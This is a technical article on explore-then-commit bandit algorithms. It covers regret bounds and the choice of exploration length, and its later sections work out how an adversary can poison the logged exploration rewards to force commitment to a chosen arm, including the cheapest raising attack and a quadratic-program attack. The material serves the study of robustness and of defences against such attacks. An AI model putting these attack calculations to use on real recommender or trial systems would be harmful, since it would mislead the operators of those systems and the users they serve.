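# Explore-then-commit bandits and poisoned feedback during exploration

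## The bandit problem, the explore-then-commit rule and the adversary

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among a fixed set of options without knowing how well each pays on average, and can find out only by trying them. William R. Thompson introduced the problem in 1933. He was concerned with medical trials and the cruelty of assigning treatments by a fixed plan while one of them looks worse and worse. The name came two decades later from Frederick Mosteller and Robert Bush's experiments on learning, in which mice chose between the two ends of a T-shaped maze and people chose between the two levers of a machine with random payoffs. The machine was called a "two-armed bandit", after the old nickname for a slot machine. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018) recount this history in *Bandit Algorithms* and add that large technology companies now use bandit algorithms for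 news recommendation, pricing and ad placement.

Explore-then-commit is one of the simplest strategies for the bandit problem. The chooser tries every option the same number of times and then stays with whichever did best. Later results cannot change this choice, so anyone who can falsify the trial results can control which option the chooser picks. Most of the evidence on such falsification is theorems and simulations, with few observations of attacks on working systems.

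### Arms, gaps and regret on a news site

As an example, suppose that a news site has three layouts for its article page, A, B and C. Each layout is an arm, and pulling an arm means choosing it for one round and observing its reward. Here, a pull shows one visitor one layout, and the reward is the share of the article the visitor scrolls through, a number between 0 and 1. The software that chooses the layouts is the learner. Visitors differ, so the same layout may earn 0.8 from one and 0.5 from the next, but each arm has a mean reward, which is its average over a very long run. All the numbers in this example are invented. The true means are 0.6 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.3 for C, but the site does not know them.

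The gap of an arm, written Δ, is the best arm's mean minus its own: 0 for A, 0.1 for B, 0.3 for C. The horizon, written T, is the total number of rounds, say 1,000 visitors. Regret is the expected reward lost by not pulling the best arm in every round. Since each pull of an arm loses that arm's gap on average, regret is a sum over the arms:

R(T) = Σᵢ Δᵢ · E[Nᵢ(T)]

Nᵢ(T) is the number of times the learner pulls arm i in T rounds, and E is the expected value. Prashanth (2018) proves this identity as the first lemma in the course notes *CS6046*. On the news site, showing C to everybody gives a regret of 300, and rotating the three layouts throughout gives about 133.

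The site has to show inferior layouts to learn that they are inferior. Lattimore and Szepesvári illustrate this dilemma with a two-lever machine. After five pulls each, the left lever has paid 0, 10, 0, 0 and 10 dollars and the right one 10, 0, 0, 0 and 0. The averages are 4 and 2 dollars, and twenty pulls remain. The right lever may be worse, or it may only have been unlucky, which a few more pulls would show.

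### The rule, run by hand

Explore-then-commit follows a fixed schedule. It needs the number of arms K, the horizon T and m, the preset number of times it pulls each arm while exploring.

1. Exploration phase: in rounds 1 to mK, pull the arms in a fixed rotation until each has had exactly m pulls, and record every reward.
2. For each arm, add up its m recorded rewards and divide by m.
3. Commitment: choose the arm with the highest average, breaking ties in any way.
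4. Pull that arm in every remaining round, whatever rewards come in.

With m = 4 the news site explores for twelve rounds. Suppose the visitors produce these rewards:

| Rounds | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 4–6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 7–9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10–12 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.30 |

A has the highest average, so the learner shows A to the remaining 988 visitors. Exploration lost 4 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.3 = 1.6 units of expected reward. If B had had the highest average, the learner would have lost a further 98.8 units over the remaining rounds, and if C had, a further 296.4. Nearly all the possible loss therefore depends on one comparison of three averages, each computed from four numbers. A larger m makes the comparison more reliable but increases the loss from exploration, so choosing m means balancing the two.

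People often use explore-then-commit without calling it that. Lattimore and Szepesvári describe the usual website test, in which a company shows ten thousand users a "buy it now" button at the top of the page and another ten thousand the same button at the bottom, and a statistician then picks the better version. If the company keeps the winner, it has effectively run explore-then-commit with K = 2 and m = 10,000. Herbert Robbins considered a related rule in 1952 that spread the forced pulls over time, and Anscombe studied exploration followed by commitment for medical trials in 1963. Other authors call the rule "explore-first", "forced exploration" or "explore-then-exploit".

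Several other learners divide exploration from exploitation less sharply. In each round, epsilon-greedy pulls a random arm with a small probability ε and otherwise pulls the arm with the best average so far. Its exploration never fully stops, although many versions let ε shrink over time. UCB (upper confidence bound) computes an optimistic estimate for each arm and pulls the arm with the highest estimate. In one version that Lattimore and Szepesvári give, the estimate is the arm's average plus √(2 log(1/δ)/n), where n is the number of times that arm has been pulled so far and δ is a small error probability, so the added term shrinks as the arm is pulled more. Arm elimination pulls all the surviving arms in rotation and permanently drops an arm once its average trails the leader's by more than chance can plausibly explain. Explore-then-commit is a version of arm elimination in which the learner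 makes all its eliminations at once, after a number of rounds fixed beforehand.

Best-arm identification is a separate task in which the learner must name the best arm after a fixed number of pulls, and reward lost during those pulls doesn't count. Zhong, Cheung and Tan (2021), in *Probabilistic Sequential Shrinking*, illustrate it with a drug company that has ten vaccine designs and can run 1,000 tests. The simplest method, which they call Uniform Pull, would test each design 100 times on a predetermined schedule. This is the exploration phase of explore-then-commit with K = 10 and m = 100, so anything that makes Uniform Pull choose the wrong design also makes explore-then-commit commit to it.

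### An adversary between the world and the learner

Poisoned feedback means rewards that an adversary has altered before the learner records them. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) describes an attacker who sits between the learner and the environment. In each round, the learner pulls an arm and the environment produces a reward. The attacker sees both and passes on a reward of her own choosing, which the learner takes as genuine. According to Jun and colleagues, large systems are open to this attack because different components select the arm, collect the reward and update the policy. An attacker can intervene when the system matches rewards to arms, or when it sends the matched data to the component that learns from them.

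Poisoned feedback changes the logged reward and leaves the arms unchanged. A visitor who saw layout A scrolled through 0.8 of the article, but the log contains 0.4. This distinguishes poisoned feedback from two related attacks. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) includes a survey of attacks on contextual bandits, which receive some information about the user before each choice. The survey lists reward poisoning alongside context poisoning (falsifying that information) and action poisoning (changing the arm that the learner selected).

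The adversary alters the site's log but not how much visitors actually read, so regret should count true rewards. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) defines it this way. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) instead treats the altered reward as what the learner actually earns. Let C be the corruption budget, the limit on the adversary's total alterations. If C is measured as Lykouris and colleagues measure it, the alterations can change the best arm's total by at most C and the learner's total by at most C, so the two versions of regret differ by at most 2C.

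Adversaries differ in when they can alter the data. In *Data Poisoning Attacks in Contextual Bandits*, Ma, Jun and colleagues (2018) describe a news site that collects clicks all day and updates its policy at night. An intruder who reaches the back end before the update edits the day's rewards, and the next morning the site behaves as the intruder wanted. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, Liu and Shroff (2019) call this an offline attack and contrast it with an online one, in which the attacker alters each reward as it arrives and the learner updates immediately. In *Beyond Reward Suppression*, Zeng, Poon and colleagues (2026) study an intruder with even less access, who can add fake records to the historical log from which a learner starts but cannot change anything after deployment.

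An adversary who edits a stored batch sees every genuine reward before altering any, and so never needs to alter more than the attack requires. An adversary working on live rewards must choose the early alterations before seeing the later rewards. Against most learners, an altered reward in round 5 may also change which arm the learner pulls in round 6. This does not happen during exploration in explore-then-commit, because rewards do not affect the schedule. The first mK records therefore amount to a single batch, whether the adversary reaches them one by one or all together. Liu and Shroff list explore-then-commit among the algorithms vulnerable to the offline attack. The algorithm chooses an arm by comparing plain averages, and requiring one average to exceed the others places linear constraints on the alterations, so the attacker's optimisation problem is easy to solve.

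Adversaries also differ in when they act within a round. A weak adversary must fix its alteration before seeing which arm the learner pulls, so it prepares an altered reward for each arm it cares about, and only the pulled arm's reward is logged. A strong adversary sees the pulled arm and its reward first. Lykouris and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues study weak adversaries, while Jun and colleagues and Wang and colleagues study strong ones. Even the weak adversary in Lykouris and colleagues' protocol knows every arm's genuine reward in the current round, the whole history, and the probabilities with which the learner will choose each arm, but not which arm will be drawn. Terms vary between papers: Wang and colleagues call this adversary "medium" and reserve "weak" for an oblivious one, which does not respond to the learner's choices. Ma and colleagues use "weak attack" and "strong attack"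 for an unrelated distinction, whether the chosen arm merely wins or wins by a set margin.

### What the adversary wants, and by what means

An adversary has a targeted goal when it wants the learner to choose a particular inferior arm, called the target arm. For example, a design agency that sells layout C would profit if the site adopted it, so C is its target arm. A rival news site's goal is untargeted because it wants A, the best arm, to lose but does not care whether B or C replaces it. With two arms, the goals are the same. With three, they differ, because dragging A's average below B's achieves the rival's goal but not the agency's. Any attack that makes the learner choose an inferior target also makes the best arm lose, so the untargeted goal never requires more corruption than the targeted one. Designers of defences have paid less attention to the targeted goal, at least according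 to *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023), which describes protection against an attacker promoting a chosen arm as an open problem even for learners built to cope with arbitrary rewards.

An attacker can tilt the comparison with a raising attack, which increases the target arm's recorded rewards, or a lowering attack, which decreases the recorded rewards of the arms better than the target. Click fraud can be a lowering attack. In an example from Lykouris and colleagues, a bot repeatedly makes searches that trigger a competitor's advertisement and never clicks on it, until the advertisement looks unpopular. Fake praise is a raising attack. Zeng and colleagues cite researchers who observed Amazon sellers recruiting reviewers in private Facebook groups and refunding the purchase in exchange for five-star reviews.

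That last case is real manipulation of feedback, though it does not show that a bandit algorithm learned from the reviews. The medical examples are further from practice. Jun and colleagues imagine an attacker who steers most patients in a trial towards one treatment, but in the same year Lattimore and Szepesvári could not name a clinical trial that had used a bandit algorithm.

### Four ways to count the cost

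Suppose the adversary in the twelve-reward example from the table wants the learner to commit to B. It lowers A's reward from 0.7 to 0.4 in round 1 and from 0.8 to 0.4 in round 7. A's recorded total drops from 2.6 to 1.9 and its average to 0.475, so the learner commits to B, whose average is 0.55. A smaller alteration would have been enough. Suppose also that this adversary is weak and does not know the rotation. In round 2 it prepared another cut of 0.4 to A's reward, but the learner pulled B, so the cut was never recorded. The size of the attack depends on how it is measured.

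| Measure | How to compute it | Cost in the example | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total magnitude | Add the absolute changes to the recorded rewards | 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 | Jun and colleagues; Wang and colleagues |
| Number of altered records | Count them | 2 | Zeng and colleagues, for added records |
| Euclidean norm | Square the changes, add them, take the root | √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 | Liu and Shroff, for offline attacks; Ma and colleagues, without the root |
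| Per-round maximum over arms | Take the largest change prepared for any arm in each round, then add over rounds | 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.1 | Lykouris and colleagues; Zhong and colleagues |

Unless another measure is stated, the corruption budget C is the total magnitude of the changes, which does not depend on how the adversary divides them among records. The Euclidean norm and the number of altered records do depend on this, and they favour different attacks. Spreading the same 0.7 evenly over A's four records would lower the Euclidean norm from 0.5 to 0.35 but double the number of altered records, while putting all of it on one record would raise the norm to 0.7 and halve the number. The Euclidean norm therefore suits an intruder who fears that someone will notice a large change. Counting altered records suits fake reviews, since a false account takes about the same effort to set up whether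 it awards one star or five.

Zeng and colleagues count added records, which complicates comparison further because an added record changes the number of observations and can change their sum. For example, a single fake 0 would lower A's average from 0.65 to 0.52. They also require every fake reward to lie within the valid range. The same limit applies to altered rewards on the news site, so an attacker can lower a reward of 0.5 by at most 0.5.

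The per-round maximum counts changes that the learner never sees, such as the cut in round 2. When the adversary alters several arms in the same round, it counts only the largest change. If the adversary had also prepared an increase of 0.3 for B in round 1, this measure would still be 1.1. Total magnitude can never exceed the per-round maximum for the same set of alterations, but Wang and colleagues warn against concluding from this that the two models are nearly the same. A strong adversary can wait until the learner pulls the best arm and alter the reward only then, whereas a weak one that cannot predict the pull may have to corrupt the best arm's reward in every round to achieve the same effect.

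### Noise, change and self-interested arms

Chance alone put A's average at 0.65 when its true mean was 0.6, and with four pulls per arm it could easily have put B ahead. Random errors fall on both sides of the true mean, and the typical error of an average of m rewards shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, so the learner can work out beforehand how wrong it is likely to be. An adversary's alterations can all push the same way, limited only by the budget and the valid range of rewards.

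When the environment changes over time, the exploration data is accurate but the mean rewards have changed since it was collected. Lattimore and Szepesvári remark that the advertisements relevant last year are surely not relevant now. A learner that has committed never reconsiders, so this change harms it much as poisoning does, but cleaning the exploration data would not help. The extreme case is the adversarial bandit, which assumes only that rewards lie in a bounded range and do not depend on the learner's current choice, so there is no fixed mean that an attacker could falsify.

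Corruption in this model need not be malicious. Lykouris and colleagues give the example of a restaurant that becomes less pleasant for a while because of construction next door. Visitors who report a bad evening are telling the truth, but the dip still counts as corruption, just as a fake review does, because the model measures departures from a fixed distribution. A guarantee against every adversary with budget C therefore also covers accidents of the same size, but protection against accidents does not guarantee protection against adversaries.

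Arms can also represent parties with their own interests. Suppose three agencies supplied the three layouts and each reported its own reading figures. Each would have a reason to inflate them, and no single party would control the log. The site could respond with payments, audits or a different contract, because the agencies want something from it. The adversary behind poisoned feedback has no contract with the learner and may alter any arm's record, including those of arms it has no stake in.

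## How many exploration pulls to make

The news site's m = 4 was arbitrary. Choosing m well requires a formula for the loss from exploration and another for the expected loss from a wrong commitment. The formulas in this section assume that the log records every reward exactly as the arm produced it, so only chance can cause a wrong commitment.

### The regret bound

The derivation needs a limit on how far rewards stray from their mean. A reward X with mean μ is 1-subgaussian if, for every number λ,

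E[exp(λ(X − μ))] ≤ exp(λ²/2)

The two sides are equal for a Gaussian (normally distributed) reward with variance 1. The condition therefore means, roughly, that large deviations are no more common than under Gaussian noise with variance 1. Lattimore and Szepesvári show that rewards between 0 and 1 more than satisfy it, so it holds when the reward is the share of an article that a visitor scrolls through.

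Let arm 1 be the best arm. Liu, Wang and Dong, in *Explore-then-commit algorithms*, a set of lecture notes, derive the bound as follows.

1. During exploration the learner pulls every arm m times. This loses m Σᵢ Δᵢ, whatever rewards come in.
2. If the learner then commits to arm i, it loses Δᵢ in each of the remaining T − mK rounds. It can only do so if arm i's average is at least as high as arm 1's. Arm 1's true mean is higher by Δᵢ, so the errors in the two averages have to make up the difference. Write D for the error in arm i's average minus the error in arm 1's average. A wrong commitment to arm i requires D ≥ Δᵢ.
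3. Averaging m independent rewards shrinks the error. For one average, the bound exp(λ²/2) becomes exp(λ²/(2m)), and for the difference of two averages it becomes E[exp(λD)] ≤ exp(λ²/m).
4. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity reaches a given level with probability at most its expected value divided by that level. Applied to exp(λD), this gives P(D ≥ Δᵢ) ≤ exp(λ²/m − λΔᵢ) for every positive λ. The right-hand side is smallest at λ = mΔᵢ/2, where it equals exp(−mΔᵢ²/4).

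Adding the two losses gives the regret bound:

R(T) ≤ m Σᵢ Δᵢ + (T − mK) Σᵢ Δᵢ exp(−mΔᵢ²/4)

The exploration term grows in proportion to m, while the commitment term falls exponentially. Because the exponent contains the square of the gap, an arm with half the gap needs four times as many pulls for the same error bound.

### Two arms with a known gap

With two arms there is only one gap, Δ, and the bound is at most Δ(m + T exp(−mΔ²/4)). Setting its derivative with respect to m to zero gives exp(mΔ²/4) = TΔ²/4. Solving for m and rounding up to a whole number of pulls gives

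m = ⌈(4/Δ²) log(TΔ²/4)⌉

where log is the natural logarithm. At this point, one more pull of each arm costs as much in exploration as it saves in expected loss after the commitment. If the formula gives less than 1, the learner pulls each arm once. This happens when the gap is so small that the wrong arm costs little even over the whole horizon.

In an example with two arms, the rewards have Gaussian noise of variance 1, the gap Δ between the mean rewards is 0.5, and the horizon T is 10,000 rounds. Then TΔ²/4 = 625, and its logarithm is 6.438. Multiplying by 4/Δ² = 16 gives 103.004, which rounds up to m = 104 pulls of each arm. Exploration takes 208 rounds and adds 104 × 0.5 = 52 to the expected regret. The probability of committing to the wrong arm is at most exp(−6.5), or about 0.0015. That mistake would lose 0.5 in each of the remaining 9,792 rounds, or 4,896 in all, so it adds at most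 about 7.4 to the expected regret. The total expected regret is therefore at most about 59.

For Gaussian rewards, the probability of a wrong commitment can also be computed exactly. Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016) use it in *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies* to derive a sharper choice, m = ⌈(2/Δ²) W(T²Δ⁴/(32π))⌉, where W(y) is the solution w of w·exp(w) = y. In the example, this gives m = 71. The table compares several values of m for the same two arms.

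| m | Exploration regret | Exact probability of a wrong commitment | Exact total regret | Bound on total regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.13 | 663 | 2,676 |
| 30 | 15 | 0.026 | 146 | 777 |
| 71 | 35.5 | 0.0014 | 43 | 94 |
| 104 | 52 | 0.00016 | 53 | 59 |
| 464 | 232 | below 10⁻¹³ | 232 | 232 |

The bound overstates the risk by a factor of about ten at m = 104, which is why it gives a larger m than the exact calculation does. Exploring too little also adds much more regret than exploring too much. Going from 71 pulls to 104 adds about 10 units of regret, while going from 71 to 30 adds about 100. Garivier and colleagues prove more generally that if m is below 4 log(T)/Δ² by some fixed proportion, regret grows as a power of T instead of logarithmically.

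### Choosing m without the gap

The formula for m depends on the gap and the horizon, and the learner may know neither. The gap matters more. If the site plans for a gap of 0.5, it makes 104 pulls of each arm. If the true gap is 0.25, the regret bound is then 508, whereas the right choice for that gap, m = 324, would reduce it to 96. But to know the gap in advance, the learner would already need to know a good deal about the arms.

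m depends on the horizon only through a logarithm, so increasing the horizon tenfold to 100,000 raises m from 104 to 140. For cases where the horizon is unknown, Liu and colleagues mention the "doubling trick". The learner guesses a horizon, and each time it runs past the guess, it doubles the guess and starts again. They say this doesn't increase regret by much.

Without the gap, the learner can choose m to protect against the worst gap it might face. Suppose that there are two arms and that the gap is at most 1. Exploration then loses at most m. The commitment loses at most TΔ exp(−mΔ²/4), and the gap that makes this largest is Δ = √(2/m). A smaller gap makes errors more likely but cheaper, and a larger one makes them more expensive but rarer. Substituting the worst gap gives

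R(T) ≤ m + 0.86 T/√m

The two terms are of the same order when m^(3/2) is of order T, so m should be of order T^(2/3), which makes the guarantee on regret of order T^(2/3) too. (The usual argument for more than two arms adds a logarithmic factor, ignored here.) In the example, T^(2/3) is about 464. Minimising the expression exactly gives 264 pulls, which lowers the guarantee only from about 862 to about 792.

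With m = 464, the learner explores for 928 rounds and loses 232, more than four times what it would lose if it had known the gap was 0.5. Nearly all of the extra exploration is unnecessary for protecting against chance, but it does make each arm's average harder for an adversary to shift.

Knowing the gap also improves the worst case. Garivier and colleagues use the gap Δ to choose m, and show that regret then never exceeds 2.04√T + Δ, whatever the gap is. For T = 10,000, this bound is 204 + Δ.

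### Letting the rewards end exploration

A fixed m has to be large enough for an unlucky run of rewards, so in a lucky run the learner keeps exploring long after it is clear which arm is better. A data-dependent stopping time avoids this. The learner pulls the arms alternately, checks the results after each pair of pulls, and commits as soon as the evidence is strong enough. It still commits only once. However, nobody can predict exactly when exploration will end, and the recorded rewards determine both the length of exploration and the choice of arm.

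When the gap is known, Garivier and colleagues use the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The learner stops exploring when one arm's total reward leads the other's by at least log(TΔ²)/Δ, which is 15.6 in the running example. The better arm's lead grows by an average of 0.5 per pair, so exploration averages a little over 31 pairs, compared with 71 or 104 for a fixed m. For a small error probability δ, a test with a fixed sample size needs about (4/Δ²) log(1/δ) pairs, and Wald's test needs about a quarter as many on average.

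A stopping time also works when the gap is unknown. After n pairs, a second rule from the same paper stops if the two averages differ by more than √(4 log(T/(2n))/n), which depends on the horizon but not the gap. In the running example, if the averages exactly equaled their true means, the learner would stop after about 69 pairs and lose about 34 in exploration, compared with 232 for the fixed m chosen without the gap. If the gap were smaller, the learner would explore for longer. Its regret never exceeds 32√T + 2Δ. The factor of 32 makes this bound too large to be informative at T = 10,000, but the bound is of order √T, whereas the guarantee for a fixed m without the gap was of order T^(2/3).

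### Separating exploration from exploitation costs a factor of two

Garivier and colleagues asked whether a well-chosen stopping time makes explore-then-commit as good as a learner that never separates exploration from exploitation. They studied the simplest case, two arms with Gaussian rewards of variance 1 and a known horizon T. The explore-then-commit learners had to alternate between the arms until they stopped exploring. The paper considers only strategies whose regret grows more slowly than any positive power of T for every pair of means under consideration. This excludes, for example, a strategy that always pulls arm 1 and so has no regret when arm 1 is best.

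For a long horizon T, the lowest achievable regret is approximately a constant times log(T)/Δ. The constant depends on the type of strategy and on whether the learner knows the gap Δ.

| | Fixed m | Data-dependent stopping time | No separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap known | 4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Gap unknown | none | 4 | 2 |

There is no constant for a fixed m with an unknown gap because no choice of m keeps regret logarithmic for every gap. If m grows in proportion to log T, it gives too few pulls for some small gaps, and if m grows faster, exploration alone causes regret that grows faster than log T. A stopping time solves this problem, but in both rows the learner still has twice the regret of the best strategy that mixes exploration with exploitation.

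The paper's proof compares the true problem with an imagined one in which the other arm is best. A good strategy must settle on a different arm in each problem, so the rewards it uses to choose must provide enough evidence to distinguish the two. If an arm's mean differs by s between the problems, each pull of that arm provides s²/2 units of evidence, and the strategy needs about log T units in total.

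An explore-then-commit learner must collect all its evidence before committing, because later rewards cannot change its choice. Suppose the learner knows the gap Δ between the two means and must distinguish its problem from an imagined one in which the means are swapped. Each mean differs by Δ between the two problems, so one pull of each arm provides Δ²/2 + Δ²/2 = Δ² units of evidence. The learner needs log(T) units, or log(T)/Δ² pairs of pulls, and loses Δ in expected reward on each pair, so its regret is log(T)/Δ.

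A learner that doesn't separate the phases can use rewards from all T rounds. It pulls the better arm most of the time, so it learns that arm's mean without adding regret. The imagined problem is therefore hard to distinguish from the real one only if it leaves this mean unchanged and raises the inferior arm's mean by 2Δ, which puts the inferior arm ahead by the known gap Δ. Each pull of the inferior arm then supplies (2Δ)²/2 = 2Δ² units of evidence, so the learner needs only log(T)/(2Δ²) of these pulls and its regret is half as large.

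When the gap is unknown, the imagined problem can be closer to the true one. Against an explore-then-commit learner, the imagined problem moves both means to just past their midpoint. Each mean shifts by about Δ/2, so a pair of pulls supplies only Δ²/4 units and the constant rises to 4. Against a learner that mixes the phases, the imagined problem raises the inferior mean by just over Δ, and the constant is 2, which UCB achieves. For the known gap, Garivier and colleagues knew of no existing algorithm that achieved 1/2, and they designed a version of UCB that does.

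They also simulated five strategies with a gap of 0.2, repeating the simulation 400,000 times. The strategies ranked as the theory predicts over long horizons, but the order was different over short ones, where the stopping rule that doesn't use the gap did very well. The other strategies overtook it only once TΔ² was much larger than 10. In the running example, TΔ² is 2,500.

The constants also predict the actual regret at a given horizon poorly. For a fixed m with a known gap, 4 log(T)/Δ is about 74 in the example, while the exact regret at m = 71 is 43. Balsubramani (2026), in *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger*, reports a similar discrepancy on published data such as movie ratings, where the regret of algorithms that are optimal for very long horizons stayed below the theoretical limit at every horizon tested.

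For more than two arms, Garivier and colleagues have only partial results. They conjecture that the factor of two remains the worst case, reached when two arms are far better than all the others. The most favourable case seems to be when all the inferior arms are equally bad. With K arms, an explore-then-commit learner with a well-designed exploration rule then has at most 1 + 1/√(K−1) times the lowest possible regret over long horizons, or about 1.33 times with ten arms.

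The proof also depends on the alternating pulls. Without that requirement, a learner could run UCB, never stop "exploring" and still formally count as explore-then-commit. Zhang and Ying present a less artificial exception in *Fast and Regret Optimal Best Arm Identification*. Their learner explores with a slightly more exploratory version of UCB until a round fixed in advance, then commits to the arm with the highest lower confidence bound (its average minus a margin for uncertainty). It achieves the optimal constant of 2, but fixing that round requires a known lower limit on the gap. With the running example's numbers, exploration would last at least about 590 rounds instead of 208, but UCB pulls the better arm in most of them. The doubled regret that Garivier and colleagues measured therefore comes from committing after pulling the arms equally often, not from commitment alone.

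### Why people still use the rule

Feedback often arrives too late for a learner to adjust after every pull. *Double Explore-then-Commit* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a clinical trial, where a treatment's outcome may take months, so waiting for each patient's result before treating the next would take far too long. Explore-then-commit can treat all its exploration patients at the same time and needs their results only once, when it commits. The paper lists crowdsourcing and marketing as other uses of explore-then-commit. It also shows that a second exploration phase, in which the learner returns to the arm it rejected, achieves the optimal constants for two arms whether or not the learner knows the gap.

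In some problems even plain explore-then-commit achieves the best possible rate. Chen and Al Kontar (2025), in *Online Learning of Optimal Sequential Testing Policies*, study one such problem, in which a decision-maker examines a stream of subjects, such as bolts leaving a factory or patients at a clinic. For each subject it can run several tests, each at a cost, before making a decision, such as whether to pass or reject a bolt. Test results are correlated, so a good policy skips tests whose results it can largely predict. The decision-maker has to learn these correlations from the subjects, and a skipped test reveals nothing about them. It also doesn't find out afterwards whether its decision was right.

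They prove that in this problem every algorithm has regret of at least order T^(2/3) in some cases. Their simplest example has one test, which costs 0.75 and shows for certain whether a bolt is good. A wrong decision costs 1. Each bolt is good with probability slightly above or below half, either (1 + ε)/2 or (1 − ε)/2, and the factory doesn't know which. Guessing costs about 0.5 per bolt, so each test costs about 0.25 more than a guess, but only tests reveal which guess is better. Finding that out takes on the order of 1/ε² tests, while always making the worse guess loses an extra ε per bolt, or εT in total. If ε is about T^(−1/3), both losses are of order T^(2/3), and no strategy can avoid both.

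One explore-then-commit algorithm runs every test on an initial group of order T^(2/3) subjects. It estimates how the results are correlated, then computes the best policy for that estimate and applies it to everyone else. Its regret is also of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can achieve a better rate.

This optimality depends on exploitation producing no information about the skipped tests. Chen and Al Kontar also describe a variant in which the reward does not depend on the missing results, for example when researchers choose which environmental sensors to run and want only the most information for the cost. Their elimination algorithm for that variant has regret of order √T. An ordinary bandit also allows √T regret, because each pull of the apparently best arm gives another observation of it. Explore-then-commit receives those observations too, but does not use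 them after committing.

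## How much altered feedback reverses the commitment

How much an adversary has to alter in the exploration records depends on the averages the learner would otherwise have compared, and on m.

### The price with two arms

Suppose that after exploration, arm 1's average reward is ahead of arm 2's by an observed gap of g. Each average is taken over m rewards, so arm 1's total is ahead by mg. Changing a recorded reward changes the difference between the totals by the same amount, so the adversary has to make changes with a total magnitude of at least mg. At exactly mg the arms tie, and with anything more arm 2 wins. The total change required is the same whether the adversary raises arm 2's rewards, lowers arm 1's, or does both.

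In the running example (two arms, Gaussian noise of variance 1, a true gap of 0.5, T = 10,000 and m = 104), reversing the commitment takes an expected 104 × 0.5 = 52 units of altered reward. The amount needed varies between runs because the difference between the arms' total exploration rewards has a standard deviation of √208, or about 14.4. In roughly two runs out of three, the amount needed lies between 38 and 66 units. The learner then loses 0.5 in each of the remaining 9,792 rounds by pulling the wrong arm, which adds 4,896 units of regret.

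Each unit of alteration thus causes about 94 units of regret. The gap doesn't affect this ratio, because it multiplies both the loss and the price:

(T − mK)Δ / (mΔ) = (T − mK)/m

With a larger m, it takes more altered feedback to reverse the commitment, and the learner then spends slightly fewer rounds committed to the wrong arm. The table uses three values of m from the previous section: the sharper choice for a known gap, the choice from the regret bound, and T^(2/3).

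| m | Expected price | Extra regret | Extra regret per unit spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | 35.5 | 4,929 | 139 |
| 104 | 52 | 4,896 | 94 |
| 464 | 232 | 4,536 | 20 |

With two arms, the expected total change to the feedback needed to reverse the commitment is mΔ, which is also the learner's regret from exploring. Exploring longer therefore raises both by the same amount. This is a poor trade for the learner, who incurs the extra regret in every run, whether or not anyone attacks.

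A learner that tunes m to the gap pulls each arm more times when the gap is small, so reversing its commitment takes more alteration. For a gap of 0.25, the regret bound gives m = 324, so a reversal takes 81 units of alteration instead of 52 and adds only 2,338 units of regret. A longer horizon increases the regret caused by each unit of alteration. If T rises to 100,000 with the gap at 0.5, m rises only to 140 and the alteration needed to 70, while the extra regret rises to 49,860, or about 712 units per unit of alteration.

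### Five arms

With more than two arms, the choice of which records to alter matters. Suppose that m = 100, the observed averages are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, and the target is the last arm. The recorded totals are 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50. (All the prices below are for a tie, so the adversary has to add a little more to win outright.)

A raising attack lifts the target's total from 50 to 90, a change of 40 units. A lowering attack has to bring every other arm's total down to 50, which takes 40 + 30 + 20 + 10 = 100 units. An adversary with the untargeted goal only has to lower the leader's total from 90 to 80, a change of 10 units.

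No attack that makes the target win has a smaller total magnitude than the raising attack. To prove this, let B and S be the totals of the leading arm and the target before the attack, and B′ and S′ their totals afterwards. The changes to an arm's records add up to at least the change in its total, so the attack costs at least

(S′ − S) + (B − B′) = (B − S) + (S′ − B′)

If the target wins, S′ is at least as large as B′, so the last bracket cannot be negative. The attack must therefore change the feedback by at least B − S in total, which is exactly how much the raising attack changes it.

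Some mixed attacks require the same total change. The adversary could lower the leader from 90 to 80 and raise the target from 50 to 80, again for 40 units. If the leader and target meet below 80, the total is larger, because the adversary has to lower two arms by one unit each to raise the target by one unit less. In general, the total for the lowering attack includes the target's distance to every better arm, whereas the total for the raising attack includes only its distance to the leader.

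If the observed averages equal the true means and T is 10,000, committing to the target adds 0.4 to the learner's regret in each of 9,500 rounds, or 3,800 units in total. The raising attack therefore causes 95 units of regret per unit of change to the feedback, and the lowering attack causes 38. The untargeted attack also causes 95, since it changes the feedback by a quarter as much as the raising attack and causes a quarter of the regret.

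Most published attacks on bandits nevertheless lower the rewards of the other arms, because they were designed for learners that keep updating. If an attacker instead raises the target arm's rewards, such a learner keeps pulling the target, and the genuine rewards gradually bring its inflated average back down. An arm that looks bad gets few further pulls, so little new evidence corrects its lowered average.

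Zeng, Poon and colleagues work out the best way for an adversary attacking UCB to divide fake records between the target and its competitors when it can add them only before deployment. If the target's true mean is well above the lowest possible reward, their attack adds one favourable record for the target, and the rest are unfavourable records for its competitors. If the target's mean is very close to the lowest possible reward, lowering the competitors far enough takes too many fake records, and about two-thirds of the records have to be favourable ones for the target. No genuine reward can undo either kind of attack after explore-then-commit has committed, so the adversary can choose whichever needs fewer fake records.

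### Minimising the Euclidean norm

Raising is no longer cheapest if the adversary wants to keep the Euclidean norm small. Liu and Shroff use this measure for their offline attack on a stored batch of rewards. For a learner that picks the arm with the highest average, their attacker solves this problem:

- Minimise the sum of the squared changes to all the records.
- For every other arm, keep the target's altered average at least ξ above that arm's altered average.

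The margin ξ is a small positive number that rules out ties. The attacker's problem is a quadratic program with linear constraints, which standard software solves efficiently. Liu and Shroff also prove that a solution always exists when rewards can take any value, because the attacker can shift each non-target arm's rewards by a constant until that arm's average is ξ below the target's.

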